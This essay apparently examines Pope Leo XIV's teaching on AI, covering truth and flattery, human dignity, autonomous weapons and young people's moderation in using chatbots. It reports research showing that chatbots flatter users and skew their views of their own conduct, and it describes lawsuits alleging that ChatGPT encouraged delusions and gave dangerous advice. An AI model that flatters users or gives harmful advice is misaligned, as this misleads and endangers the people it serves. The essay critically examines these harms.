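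Leo can reply that it matters who the selection is for. Everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same front page, can argue about it with other readers, and will sometimes find something unwelcome on it. He says that people who replace other people with AI systems end up in "a world of mirrors", where everything is made in their own image. The flattery research supports him. The premise therefore holds for flattering chatbots and for feeds tuned to hold attention, but is much less convincing for AI in general.

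It is harder to show that users mistake the picture for reality. Most people who talk to a chatbot know that it is one. In support of Leo's view, the BBC research found that just over a third of UK adults completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries, as do almost half of those under 35. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. But as the title suggests, users may accept a rough answer because it is good enough for their purpose, without mistaking it for anything better.

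The experiment on stated sources gives Leo a better reply than the surveys do. Even people who believed that an AI had written the flattery came away with too kind a view of their own conduct. So the argument requires only that the tool can leave users with a false belief about something else, such as who was to blame for a quarrel, even if they aren't fooled about the tool itself.

If displacement means fewer hours with friends, the best evidence partly contradicts Leo. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the flattering chatbot spent about as much time with others as people with the neutral one.

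The researchers did find that people with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. These people also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice. Leo's sentence is about what people value rather than how they spend their time, so these results are closer to his fear than the finding about hours. But the difference in satisfaction is only about a fifth of a point, on a measure the researchers had registered as exploratory. And because the comparison is between two chatbots, it is evidence against flattery more than against AI. It also offers little evidence about prayer, which Leo most wanted to protect.

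Leo says only that the tools "can" do this, so his argument needs to hold just for some products and some users, and it probably does. The headlines that left out "can" attributed a much stronger claim to him, which the evidence doesn't support.

### An image, a novel, a companion and a proof

A synthetic image with a clear label provides the disclosure Leo asks for. Like a painting, it can show something that never happened without presenting it as real. People may be misled, though, if someone copies it without the label. In a separate trial, Full Fact identified 39 major chatbot errors in five months. In one case, most of the models its staff asked misidentified an AI-generated picture of a cabin window as a real one from a Ryanair flight. A reader who asks a chatbot about an unlabelled copy may therefore end up more misled than before.

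Accuracy hardly applies to a novel, since a novelist who describes a murder that never happened is not lying. A novelist who used AI can still be dishonest about authorship, but Leo's rule about marking what AI has "generated or manipulated" is difficult to apply here. The rule clearly covers a book that a model produced from a one-line request, but it is much less clear whether it covers a book whose author used a model to tidy the dialogue.

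A label would not address Leo's deeper complaint. He writes that AI risks turning audiences into passive consumers of "unthought thoughts", and that people who surrender their imagination to machines are burying the talents God gave them. This complaint depends on the religious sense of truth because it is a claim about what people are for. A reader who doesn't share Leo's faith might agree that something is lost, but could also reasonably judge the novel by how good it is.

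When an AI companion, a chatbot used as a friend, partner or confidant, says "I care about you", the statement may be false. Leo thinks it is at least deceptive, above all for the most vulnerable, because chatbots simulate a relationship by imitating feelings. He assumes that the chatbot does not care. That may well be right, but no accepted test would settle it, so a developer cannot score the sentence as an error the way it would a wrong date.

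A finding from Ibrahim and colleagues supports Leo here. Over the three weeks, people felt slightly more understood by their chatbot, and more so if it flattered them. The chatbot cannot have been getting to know them, because the researchers reset its history after every conversation, though participants may have become better at explaining themselves. Labelling it as AI would not have helped, since they already knew what it was. In this case Leo wants regulation that goes beyond labels and protects people from forming emotional attachments to chatbots.

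Mathematics provides the clearest counterexample to Leo's claim, in his January message, that systems like Anthropic's AI, Claude, offer approximations of the truth at best. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

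A system that works with probabilities helped to find a truth that had eluded mathematicians for more than 160 years, which is hard to square with Leo's words "at best". A defender of Leo could say that the certainty comes from Lean, not from Claude, since a language model suggests steps because they are likely and Lean accepts only the ones that follow. That explains why mathematicians can trust the proof, but it doesn't justify "at best", because Claude still helped to find it. The proof does fit Leo's advice that users always look for outside validation of the sources an AI gives them, and it is hard to imagine a more thorough example.

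Leo's sentence works better as a warning about AI output that nobody has checked. People now ask chatbots about things like breaking news and quarrels with friends, and nothing like the proof checker Lean exists to verify those answers.

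## Human dignity: the argument and its critics

Leo's argument about dignity starts from the religious sense of truth in his messages. He has given the argument in pieces to different audiences, and two Vatican documents from the last years of Pope Francis fill most of the gaps. It has four steps:

1. God made every human being in his image.
2. A person's worth therefore comes from being human and does not depend on ability.
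3. No machine can therefore lower that worth by performing better.
4. People should therefore judge a technology by what it does to persons.

### How the steps connect

In *General Audience* (2026), his talk in St Peter's Square on 9 September, Leo discussed dignity in *Gaudium et Spes*, the Second Vatican Council's 1965 document on the Church in the modern world. According to Rome Reports' *Human Dignity* (2026), he said that dignity depends on being a creature made in God's image, not on what a person has, does or achieves. He also said that conscience, freedom and the capacity to seek the truth express this dignity.

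All three are abilities, and a newborn baby has none of them yet. If being in God's image meant having them, worth would depend on ability. The Vatican's doctrine office had addressed this problem in its April 2024 declaration *Dignitas Infinita* ("Infinite Dignity"), using the philosopher Boethius's old definition of a person as an individual substance of a rational nature. A baby and a patient in a coma both have a rational nature because they are human, although neither can reason at the moment. On this view, abilities express a person's worth but do not create it. Critics such as the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer reject this because they think moral status should depend on what an individual can feel or want, not on its species.

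The comparison with machines comes from *Antiqua et Nova* ("Old and New"), a note on AI that the Vatican's doctrine office and department for culture and education issued in January 2025. They warned that people who treat human and artificial intelligence as nearly the same thing may start to value human beings for the work they can do. The reasoning is sound. If ability was never the source of a person's worth, a more capable machine does not reduce that worth. A radiologist whose hospital buys a system that reads scans better may lose income, status or a job, but has the same worth as before.

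The conclusion about judging technology doesn't yet follow, because if nothing can lower a person's worth, it isn't obvious how a technology could threaten it. The argument also needs the premise that anyone with this worth has a claim to be treated in certain ways, and an explanation of what people who keep their worth still lose when others treat them badly.

*Dignitas Infinita*, from the Vatican's doctrine office, distinguishes four kinds of dignity. Ontological dignity is the worth a person has simply by existing, and nobody can lose it. Moral dignity depends on how people use their freedom, so a torturer damages his own. Social dignity depends on living conditions, and extreme poverty harms it. Existential dignity depends on whether people can experience their own lives as worth living, which illness, addiction or violence at home may prevent. If a swindler clones a grandson's voice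 and talks a woman out of her savings, her ontological dignity is intact, but she may end up in conditions that damage her social dignity, and the swindler has damaged his own moral dignity. When Leo says that a technology threatens dignity, he must mean that it threatens moral, social or existential dignity, or that someone is ignoring people's ontological dignity.

### What Leo asks for in the name of dignity

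Leo applied the argument to AI in three talks between August and October 2026. On 21 August he spoke to Catholic members of parliaments, whose annual meeting had human dignity and AI as its theme. In his *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting* (2026), he proposed testing any technology by whether it helps people to become "more fraternal and responsible" toward themselves and one another. This test goes well beyond avoiding harm, since a spreadsheet probably wouldn't pass it even though nobody thinks spreadsheets offend against dignity.

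His examples of harm are more useful than the test. He described a "subtle form of domination" in which algorithms determine who is seen and who stays invisible, digital platforms shape public debate without accountability, and optimising systems comes before the dignity of workers. He also worried that AI might reduce people and relationships to "data and simulations", and that poorer nations would come to depend on richer ones. In each example, some people have power over others without being accountable to them.

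In *Text of Pope Leo's Sept. 16 general audience* (2026), Leo acknowledges that technology and AI open new possibilities and bridge distances, but says people risk getting used to delegating to algorithms decisions that belong to the human conscience alone. The Italian broadcaster Sky TG24 turned this into an order in the headline of its report, *Papa Leone XIV sull'AI* (2026), "Never delegate to algorithms decisions that belong only to man". Leo had described a habit people might slip into, and he didn't list the decisions he meant.

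On 30 October, Leo addressed a meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life had organised with the Future of Life Institute, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. The audience included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute. In the Italian text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), Leo says that certain decisions must never be delegated, and that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must remain subject to effective, informed and responsible human control.

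These are different rules. A judge who reads a computer's risk score, understands how the program produced it and is free to ignore it has kept control but delegated part of the work. If Leo means that no machine may take part in such decisions, he would have to object to much existing medicine and policing. The longer sentence supports the milder reading, that a person must be able to understand and overrule the machine. That rule is more practical, but what it requires depends on what counts as "effective".

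Leo also told the scientists that machines are tools, not persons, and he objected to proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood. He gave two reasons. The practical one is that legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave victims facing "a faceless entity". This is a good reason that requires no religious belief, since a company that could blame its own software in court would have an incentive to do so.

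His other reason, quoted from *Magnifica Humanitas*, is that AI systems do not live through experiences, have no body, do not pass through joy and pain, and do not know from the inside what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. This fits less well with the rest of his argument, because a newborn doesn't know what work or responsibility means either. If a lack of abilities doesn't count against the baby, it is hard to see why it should count against the machine. Leo could say that the baby has a human nature and the machine doesn't, but then his reason for excluding the machine would be the belief about God's image, and the list of missing experiences would only be an illustration. A non-believer who relied on the list alone would have to reconsider if a future system turned out to feel pain.

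### Macklin and Pinker

The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin criticized appeals to dignity in a 2003 editorial in the medical journal BMJ, titled "Dignity is a useless concept". She argued that in medical ethics such appeals are either slogans or mean respect for persons and their autonomy, their capacity to make their own decisions. People who demand to die with dignity, for example, usually want the right to refuse treatment. Respect for persons already requires doctors to obtain consent, keep confidences, and avoid discrimination and abuse. Macklin concluded that medical ethics could drop the word "dignity" without losing anything.

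Her objection fits Leo's speech to the legislators rather well. He asked for laws that protect users from exploitation, preserve their privacy and make the use of new technologies transparent. A legislator unfamiliar with the doctrine of the image of God could support all three because people should control their own lives, and the laws would be the same if Leo had left out the word "dignity".

The psychologist Steven Pinker went further in "The Stupidity of Dignity", a 2008 article in The New Republic. He attacked a volume of essays on dignity from the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush. Pinker complained that its contributors contradicted each other, saying both that slavery is wrong because it takes away a person's dignity and that nothing can take dignity away. He argued that ideas of what is dignified vary with time and place, and that people willingly give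 up some dignity for other goods, as when they have a colonoscopy for the sake of their health.

Pinker's most serious charge was that appeals to dignity can do harm. Rulers and religious authorities have used the dignity of a state, a leader or a creed to justify repression, and he cited the death sentence that Iran's leader issued against the novelist Salman Rushdie. He feared that officials would use such a vague word to forbid research and medical treatment that people wanted and hurt nobody.

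Catholic teaching gives him some examples. In *Dignitas Infinita*, the doctrine office lists poverty, war and human trafficking as violations of dignity, but also surrogacy, assisted suicide and sex-change operations. On 16 September, a few minutes after his remark about algorithms, Leo quoted a passage of *Gaudium et Spes* that condemns abortion and euthanasia together with genocide and slavery. Many people who agree about slavery think a terminally ill patient's dignity is a reason to allow assisted death. Both sides appeal to dignity, so appealing to it can't settle the dispute. A government could also invoke dignity to ban a chatbot that a competent adult wants to talk to, because it judges the conversation to be beneath her.

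### Kant, and what a non-believer can accept

Macklin's proposal doesn't easily cover people who have no autonomy to respect. A man with advanced dementia can't consent to anything, and may not notice if the staff of his care home mock him on video. Most people think the staff wrong him anyway. Macklin can say they have failed to respect a person, since she wrote of respect for persons as well as for their autonomy. But then she needs to explain why he still counts as a person with a claim to respect. The concept of dignity is supposed to explain the same thing, so the disagreement is then partly about which word to use.

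Immanuel Kant gave the best-known account of human dignity that does not begin with humans being made in God's image. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he divided what people value into things with a price, which can be replaced by an equivalent, and things with dignity, which cannot. Nobody may therefore use a being with dignity merely as a means to somebody else's ends. For Kant, rational beings have dignity because they can set their own ends and give themselves a moral law. A factory owner may use a worker's labour, since the worker has agreed to it for reasons of his own, but may not treat the worker as a part to wear out and replace.

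Kant's version of dignity can decide real cases, which partly answers the complaint about vagueness. After the September 2001 attacks, Germany passed a law that allowed its air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner before the hijackers could use it as a weapon. In 2006 the country's Constitutional Court struck down the law as it applied to planes carrying innocent people. The judges held that the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects in an operation to save others. The ruling was clear, though many people think it was wrong because the passengers would probably have died anyway.

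Distinguishing four kinds of dignity answers Pinker's charge of contradiction, because a slave can lose social dignity while keeping ontological dignity. The colonoscopy example concerns looking dignified, which is another sense of the word. But anyone who says that a technology violates dignity must now say which kind, and often a more exact description of the harm ("it takes her savings", "it makes him lonely") is enough without mentioning dignity.

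The worry about freedom is harder to answer. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a town's ban on a nightclub show in which customers threw a man with dwarfism, Manuel Wackenheim. He had agreed to the show and wore protective gear, but the judges ruled that it offended human dignity. Wackenheim took the case to the UN Human Rights Committee, arguing that the ban had damaged his dignity by costing him his job. The committee rejected his claim in 2002. Unless the show harmed other people, the ban protected Wackenheim only from his own choice. A defender of the ban can say that the show degraded others with dwarfism, but that is an argument about harm to others, which Pinker would accept as a reason to restrict freedom.

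A non-believer can accept most of what Leo derives from the belief that God made human beings in his image without sharing that belief. The view that worth doesn't depend on achievement has wide support outside the Church. National Catholic Register's *Human Dignity and Human Frailty at the Heart of 'Magnifica Humanitas'* notes that dignity became part of constitutions and human rights law after the Second World War, and that Leo's encyclical repeats John Paul II's praise for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The countries that adopted the declaration in 1948 did not agree on where dignity comes from. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in the preparatory discussions, liked to say that people agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why. Someone who accepts equal worth without agreeing on its source can also accept that machines don't lower it, and that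 technology should be accountable to the people it affects.

Leo doubts that this agreement is stable. In his audience of 9 September, he warned that modern values become distorted when people lose sight of their "divine source". Kant's theory has more trouble than the Catholic one explaining why a baby has dignity, because it bases dignity on the capacity to reason and choose. Kantians disagree about how to solve this problem. Kant also wrote of rational beings in general, so a machine that really set its own ends would have a claim to dignity under his theory, which Leo's argument rules out from the start. Believers and Kantians can still work together on privacy and weapons, but they might disagree sharply about the rights of AI systems.

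### Ranking patients

Leo told the legislators that dignity and the Church's other social principles provide "sure criteria" for judging technology. These criteria are hard to apply in medicine, because doctors sometimes have to choose between patients. Leo's *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV to participants* (2025) went to a congress in Rome that called dignity the challenge for AI in medicine. Hospitals have long ranked patients by formula. Since 2002, for example, the United States has offered donated livers largely in order of a score that uses blood tests to estimate how soon each patient is likely to die.

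The principle forbids a ranking that treats some patients as worth more than others. A program may not prefer the rich or the clever, or mark people down simply for having a disability. In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican also rejects using AI to decide who gets treatment mainly on the basis of economic measures or efficiency. In the journal Science in 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues showed how an economic measure had biased a program that many US hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The program used each patient's predicted future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, so the program ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. The researchers calculated that fixing the bias would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from about 18% to 47%.

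Once the ranking is free of such faults, the principle soon stops giving guidance. Suppose a hospital has one intensive care bed and two patients. A 30-year-old woman has an 80% chance of survival with the bed and 60% without it. A 75-year-old man has a 40% chance with it and 10% without. The bed would add 30 percentage points to his chances and 20 to hers, so a program built to save the most lives would give it to him. But if she would live another 50 years after surviving and he another 10, the bed would add an average of ten years of life if she got it and three if he did. A program built to save the most years would therefore give it to her. A lottery would give each of them an equal chance of getting the bed.

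Defenders of each of the three rules can say that it treats patients as having equal worth. The Vatican's concern for the most fragile is a reason not to add up years of life, because that method nearly always puts old people last, but it doesn't settle whether to hold a lottery or save the most lives. Insisting on a human decision doesn't help much either. A doctor faces the same choice, and if the program predicts survival better than the doctor does, a patient may die each time the doctor wrongly overrides it. *Antiqua et Nova* nevertheless reserves decisions about treatment for human beings. The best reason for this requirement is probably that patients and families need somebody who can explain the decision and answer for it, which a hospital can arrange while still using the program's estimates.

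### Weapons that select their targets

Leo is firmest about weapons. On 30 October he repeated Francis's view that nobody should ever let a machine decide to take a human life. He also encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person choosing them.

The argument from dignity is that killing someone is among the gravest things one person can do to another, and that a person should at least have to judge whether it is justified. A weapon that matches a heat signature or a face to a pattern makes no such judgement, so the person it kills has been treated only as data. Kantians can accept this argument as easily as Catholics can, since it is close to the German judges' reasoning about the airliner.

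The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the main case against a ban on autonomous weapons. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and exhaustion, and Arkin argues that robots without these emotions might one day obey the laws of war better than people do. If he is right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths, and those civilians have dignity too. A ban still follows if dignity means that nobody may die by a machine's choice, even if more people die as a result. But if dignity means that every life counts equally, the answer depends on which weapons kill fewer innocent people. Leo takes the stricter view, although his argument would be stronger if he addressed the possibility that a ban would lead to more deaths.

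The principle barely applies to an automatic gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, because its target is not a person. But it extends beyond weapons. In the English text that Catholic Culture quotes, Leo warns that a person on a "target list" or in a border control database may be reduced to a data point. The Italian text refers to a list of suspects, which sounds more like police work than war. Police and border officers can usually question the person and correct a mistake, so human control is a more practical safeguard in their work than in the use of fast weapons.

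### Comforting a lonely person

An 84-year-old widow with few visitors might talk to an AI companion every evening, knowing that it is a machine, and feel better afterwards. In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican insists that AI can only simulate a human relationship and that nobody should misrepresent it as a person. In this example, the companion's maker has not done so. The widow's worth is unchanged, and her existential dignity, the sense that her life is worth living, may well have improved.

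The principle does decide some related cases. If the maker designed the companion to beg her not to log off, or to steer her towards buying things, it would be using her loneliness as a means to profit. If her children stopped visiting because she had the chatbot, they would be treating her as a problem someone else had solved and failing to give her what they owe her, whatever the chatbot did.

It does not follow that anyone should take the companion away. She is an adult who has chosen it, and banning it because the comfort is beneath her would be the kind of interference that Pinker feared. Leo's test is whether a technology makes people more fraternal and responsible, and the answer may differ from one widow to the next. Whether the companion encourages her to ring an old friend or makes her less likely to is a question of fact. Macklin's terms, consent and exploitation, are about as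 useful here as Leo's, except perhaps in explaining why her children should still visit if she says she doesn't mind them staying away.

### Doing a worker's job better

Leo's argument is most reassuring when a machine does a job better than a person, because the person keeps all of the worth that Leo is talking about. A society that ranks people by their productivity can't offer this consolation, which will matter more as AI systems outperform people at more kinds of work.

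Catholic social teaching holds that work is more than a way to earn money. John Paul II argued in his 1981 encyclical *Laborem Exercens* that the value of work comes first from the person doing it, and only then from what it produces. Losing a job can therefore damage someone's social dignity, and often their existential dignity too. Wackenheim made much the same claim about his job at the nightclub.

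The dignity argument doesn't require employers to keep people in jobs that machines do better. If a system finds tumours that a radiologist misses, keeping the less accurate reader for the sake of the radiologist's dignity would harm patients, who have a claim too. But the argument does limit how employers may make the change. *Gaudium et Spes* condemns working conditions that treat people as "mere tools for profit", and a warehouse that uses software to set a pace its staff can't sustain is a fair example, even if nobody loses a job. Leo also told the scientists that justice now includes access to the benefits of innovation, so a firm that keeps all the savings and leaves its former staff with nothing would be acting against his teaching. The dignity argument leaves open how much the firm owes them and whether the money should come as wages, retraining or a public income, which are questions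 for economics and politics.

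## Discipline: limiting one's own use of AI

Aleteia's *Leo XIV to young Catholics get off the couch* (2026) translates Leo's words for restraint in the Halleluya message as "moderation and discipline". The Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of Catholic doctrine first published in 1992, uses the same words in its section on newspapers and broadcasting, which tells users to "practice moderation and discipline". The Catechism's reason is that mass media can make people passive, and so less vigilant about what they see and hear. Word on Fire, a Catholic media organisation, traces the idea back to the Second Vatican Council, whose bishops asked everyone, especially the young, to get used to "moderation and self-control" with the media.

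Leo gave the young people in Fortaleza advice that the Church had already given to television viewers. How well that advice suits AI depends on what kind of moderation he means.

### Temperance

In Catholic moral teaching, moderation belongs to temperance, one of the four cardinal virtues. The *Catechism* defines temperance as the virtue that "moderates the attraction of pleasures" and gives balance in the use of created goods. It therefore governs the desire for things worth having, such as food, wine or company, and is not needed for things that are simply bad.

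In the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether the rule of temperance depends on the need of the present life*, the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas asked how much of a good thing is enough. He answered that pleasant things serve some need of life, and that this need sets the limit on their use. He took "need" to include what a person requires to live decently as well as what keeps them alive. He also thought a temperate person may enjoy things that meet no need, if they do no harm and suit the time, place and company. He quoted Augustine's advice to use things with "the moderation of a user not the attachment of a lover".

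On this view, the limit depends on the purpose of the use, and hours are only a rough guide. A girl who spends two hours on a video call with her grandmother may be using her phone temperately, while her brother may be using his intemperately if he checks a feed for five minutes during dinner.

Temperance differs from three other ways of using something less. A man who gives up his phone for Lent is abstaining, which the Church admires, but Leo has not asked young people to do it. A pupil whose school locks her phone away is obeying a rule, and may want the phone as badly as ever. If a company removes autoplay, its users may watch less without deciding to. A person can also want too little. Farrell, in *A Companion to the Summa, Volume III*, lists "insensibility" as a defect of temperance and distinguishes it from self-denial, so a teenager who despises all technology isn't the ideal either.

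Aquinas followed Aristotle in separating the temperate person, who no longer much wants the excess, from the merely continent one, who wants it but resists. "Discipline" suggests the more strenuous effort of the continent person. *Aquinas on Temperance* (2017) treats well-ordered feelings as one of the main features of temperance, so the virtue involves more than willpower. But people usually have to start with willpower. According to the Catechism, they acquire virtues by repeated effort until the good act comes more easily, so a rule such as "no phone after nine" is a form of training. The same passage says that keeping one's moral balance is not easy for people "wounded by sin", and that they need God's grace to persevere. Leo gave his advice in the middle of a message about prayer, and he almost certainly didn't expect his listeners to rely on willpower alone.

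AI fits this scheme less neatly than a social media feed does. Aquinas was thinking chiefly of food, drink and sex, and a feed resembles them in offering a pleasure that people find hard to stop. A chatbot that writes an essay mostly offers relief from effort. Aquinas addressed that with a lesser virtue, *studiositas*, or studiousness, which he counted as a part of temperance. It restrains the desire to know useless or harmful things and overcomes reluctance to make the effort to learn. That reluctance is usually the bigger problem for a student with a chatbot.

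### Why Leo chose Carlo Acutis

Acutis was born in London in 1991 to Italian parents and grew up in Milan, where he went to a Jesuit school named after Leo XIII. He learned to program and built websites for his parish and for volunteering at his school. His best-known project was an online catalogue of Eucharistic miracles, events in which Catholics believe the bread or wine of the Mass visibly turned into flesh or blood. He died of leukaemia on 12 October 2006, aged 15, and later became the first saint of the millennial generation.

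Leo explained his choice in a live video conversation with American teenagers in November 2025. National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Answers Questions From 5 Teens* (2025) has the transcript. Leo said Acutis used his computer skills to help people grow in their faith, and also prayed, taught others and served the poor. According to Leo, Acutis limited his weekly leisure time on devices and "because of this discipline" kept his priorities clear. Leo didn't specify the limit, but popular accounts of Acutis's life usually put it at one hour of video games a week.

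Acutis's limit of an hour a week applied to leisure. He must have spent far longer than that at the computer, since he was building websites, so his example doesn't support the view that screens are bad in themselves. It illustrates Aquinas's rule, because he judged the computer by what he was using it for.

His example is weaker evidence that self-imposed limits work today. He died the year before Apple released the first iPhone and 16 years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A games console of his time didn't send him notifications throughout the day or use data from millions of other players to keep him playing. He also had an intense religious life to return to, which many teenagers do not. His habit of making things for other people carries over best to AI. A 15-year-old can imitate it with a chatbot at least as easily as with the software of 2006.

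### From Indianapolis to Fortaleza

Leo praised Acutis on 21 November 2025, in a conversation between the Vatican and a national Catholic youth conference in Indianapolis. Reuters' *Don't let AI do your homework, Pope Leo tells US youth* (2025) put the audience at about 15,000. Leo brought up Acutis in reply to Chris Pantelakis from Las Vegas, who said he often found himself endlessly scrolling on his phone. In a separate question about AI, Micah Alcisto from Honolulu said that he and many others relied on ChatGPT for essays, maths problems and history questions, and asked what they should be cautious of.

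Leo's reply is still the most detailed advice on AI that he has given to young people. He said he had encouraged a recent conference in Rome to work on policies to protect them, but that safety also depends on education and personal responsibility. Filters and guidelines can help, he said, but "they cannot make choices for you". He told them to use AI in ways that help them grow, and not to ask it to do their homework. He also said they should use it so that "if it disappeared tomorrow" they would still know how to think, create, act on their own and form real friendships.

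In June 2026, Leo XIV spoke to young people about screens twice in three days, without mentioning AI either time. He first did so in a video for the fiftieth anniversary of the Steubenville youth conferences, which a Franciscan university in Ohio runs. Catholic Standard's *true joy isn’t found in ‘endless scrolling’ on social media* reports that the university had planned four conferences on its own campus that summer and 15 more across North America. In the video, released on 20 June as *Videomessaggio del Santo Padre* (2026), Leo says that the joy Saint Francis knew does not come from hours in front of a screen. He objects mostly to the lost time, which his listeners could have spent on silent prayer, friends, family, study or sport.

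Two days later he met children of Vatican employees at their summer camp. They were aged 3 to 13, according to Aleteia's *Our brains are extraordinary! Use them, Pope urges kids* (2026). A boy called Federico told him that they had a wonderful time at the camp without their phones, but found it almost impossible to put them down at home. Leo's *Greeting to the participants in the "Estate Ragazzi in Vaticano"* (2026) includes practical suggestions, such as not looking at a phone after a certain time in the evening or keeping certain hours for talking with the family. He also told the older children that the apps on their phones are "designed to make us dependent".

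Another child asked Leo to share a secret from his travels. He said he had trusted a GPS several times, in Italy, in Peru and once in the United States, and ended up stuck on the wrong road. The lesson he drew was that people should learn to think for themselves. "I do not need my phone if my brain is working!" he said, though he admitted that it could be useful.

The July message added less than its headlines suggested. For the first time in these talks to the young, Leo gave the same advice for AI and social media. He also made Acutis a model for using both, whereas in November he had presented Acutis only as an answer to scrolling. To his earlier reasons for discipline, which were lost time, dependency and stunted growth, he added the "unreal world", a worry about what users come to believe and value. But he gave the principle without the instructions, leaving out the homework rule, the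 test of whether AI could disappear tomorrow and the evening limit. He also omitted his earlier remark about apps designed to create dependency.

### An essay due on Friday

Acutis's method, a weekly allowance of time, wouldn't much help a 17-year-old who has to write a history essay on why the First World War began. She might spend an hour with a chatbot going through the alliances of 1914, or get it to write the whole essay in under a minute. The more of the work the chatbot does, the less time she spends with it, so a strict time limit would favour the worst use.

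If she asks the AI to explain the alliances, she is doing what Leo recommends, as long as she ends up understanding them. She can check by closing the window and explaining them to somebody else, which is more or less his disappearance test applied to one evening. The risk is that she then asks for summaries of all her reading and never opens the books. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV worries that quick answers and summaries may extinguish the desire to ask questions, which bears fruit only over time.

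She could also write a draft and ask a chatbot to criticize it. This is probably her best option, because she has already done the thinking and can judge whether the criticism is fair. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots tend to flatter, so she would do better to ask which paragraph is weakest than whether the essay is good. She should then fix that paragraph herself. If she accepts a rewritten version of every paragraph, the chatbot will have written the essay for her.

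In November, Leo ruled out having AI write a student's essay for her. Doing so would usually deceive her teacher, but his objection applies even if the teacher permits it, because the essay was meant to make her work something out. A student who has AI write only one essay in five is still not using it with moderation. Leo covers this point better in the encyclical than in the July message, writing that education about AI includes learning "when and for what purpose it ought not to be used". For an essay, then, discipline means abstaining from this one use of AI while using it freely in other ways.

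The student might reply that she will spend her working life in offices where AI drafts everything, so she is practising a skill that nobody will need. The same objection applies to Leo's GPS story, because most drivers have forgotten how to plan a route on paper and most still get where they are going. Taken literally, his test would rule out satellite navigation and pocket calculators. But he named the abilities he wanted people to keep, and working out why a war began is much closer to "how to think" than finding the road to Tivoli is. His argument would still hold if AI became better than people at explaining wars, because it depends on the student keeping her ability to think, not on anyone needing her essay.

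She will be most tempted to use the chatbot to write the essay if she still has an empty page late on Thursday night. She will be tired, and the chatbot that explained the alliances at six o'clock will also write the essay at eleven, in the same window, if she asks.

### Willpower against design

The main objection to Leo's advice is that it pits a teenager's willpower against companies that employ skilled people to find out what keeps users on their products and can test ideas on millions of them. *Two Magnificences*, a secular response to the encyclical on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, adds that the part of the brain that controls impulses is still maturing in adolescence. On this view, the duty to limit use falls on companies and the states that can compel them, and the pope should be addressing them instead of teenagers.

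Leo had conceded most of the objection's premise when he told the children at the camp that apps are designed to make people dependent. Federico's question also supports the objection. The children got through the day without phones because adults had arranged a camp where nobody used one and there was plenty else to do, not because the children had become temperate. At home, with the same characters and phones, they struggled. Whether self-imposed limits hold is a question for research, but Federico's testimony isn't encouraging.

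Some of the harms that people attribute to chatbots have little to do with overuse. On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Florida had sued in June. In the suits, described in Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the attorneys general allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

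The courts have yet to decide these allegations. If they are true, limiting use would offer little protection. A boy who uses a chatbot for only ten minutes a week can still get dangerous medical advice, and he can't be expected to recognise the danger, since he asked because he didn't know the answer. Someone experiencing a delusion is even less able to exercise the judgement that discipline requires. Parents who relied on a company's assurance that the product was safe may have had no reason to set limits.

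Instead of relying on students to limit their own use, the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans in September 2026 on students' use of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Education Week reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) that New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of every age. The 17-year-old with the essay could still use AI in New York. The Los Angeles rule would prevent the student from using it for explanations and criticism as well as for ghostwriting.

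A ban protects a child from a temptation she probably couldn't resist, and for an eight-year-old that seems right. The case is weaker for a student about to leave school. If people acquire temperance through repeated choices, as the Catechism teaches, a student who has never been allowed to choose will get her first practice at university or work, unsupervised. Schools also have little control over how students use AI at home. New York's distinction between younger and older pupils fits Leo's teaching better than a ban for everyone. However, the encyclical also asks schools to offer what the digital world can't, such as time for learning together, and a pause in AI use might help them do that.

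### What Leo asks of companies and states

Leo's other texts spread responsibility more widely than the July message, which on its own could fairly be criticized for leaving the whole job to the young. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV writes that parents alone can hardly resist business models that make money from attention and time. He wants legislators to set age limits and hold providers accountable "rather than shifting the whole burden of control onto families". He adds that those who design or finance systems that exploit people's weaknesses bear a moral responsibility, because they are treating a person as a means.

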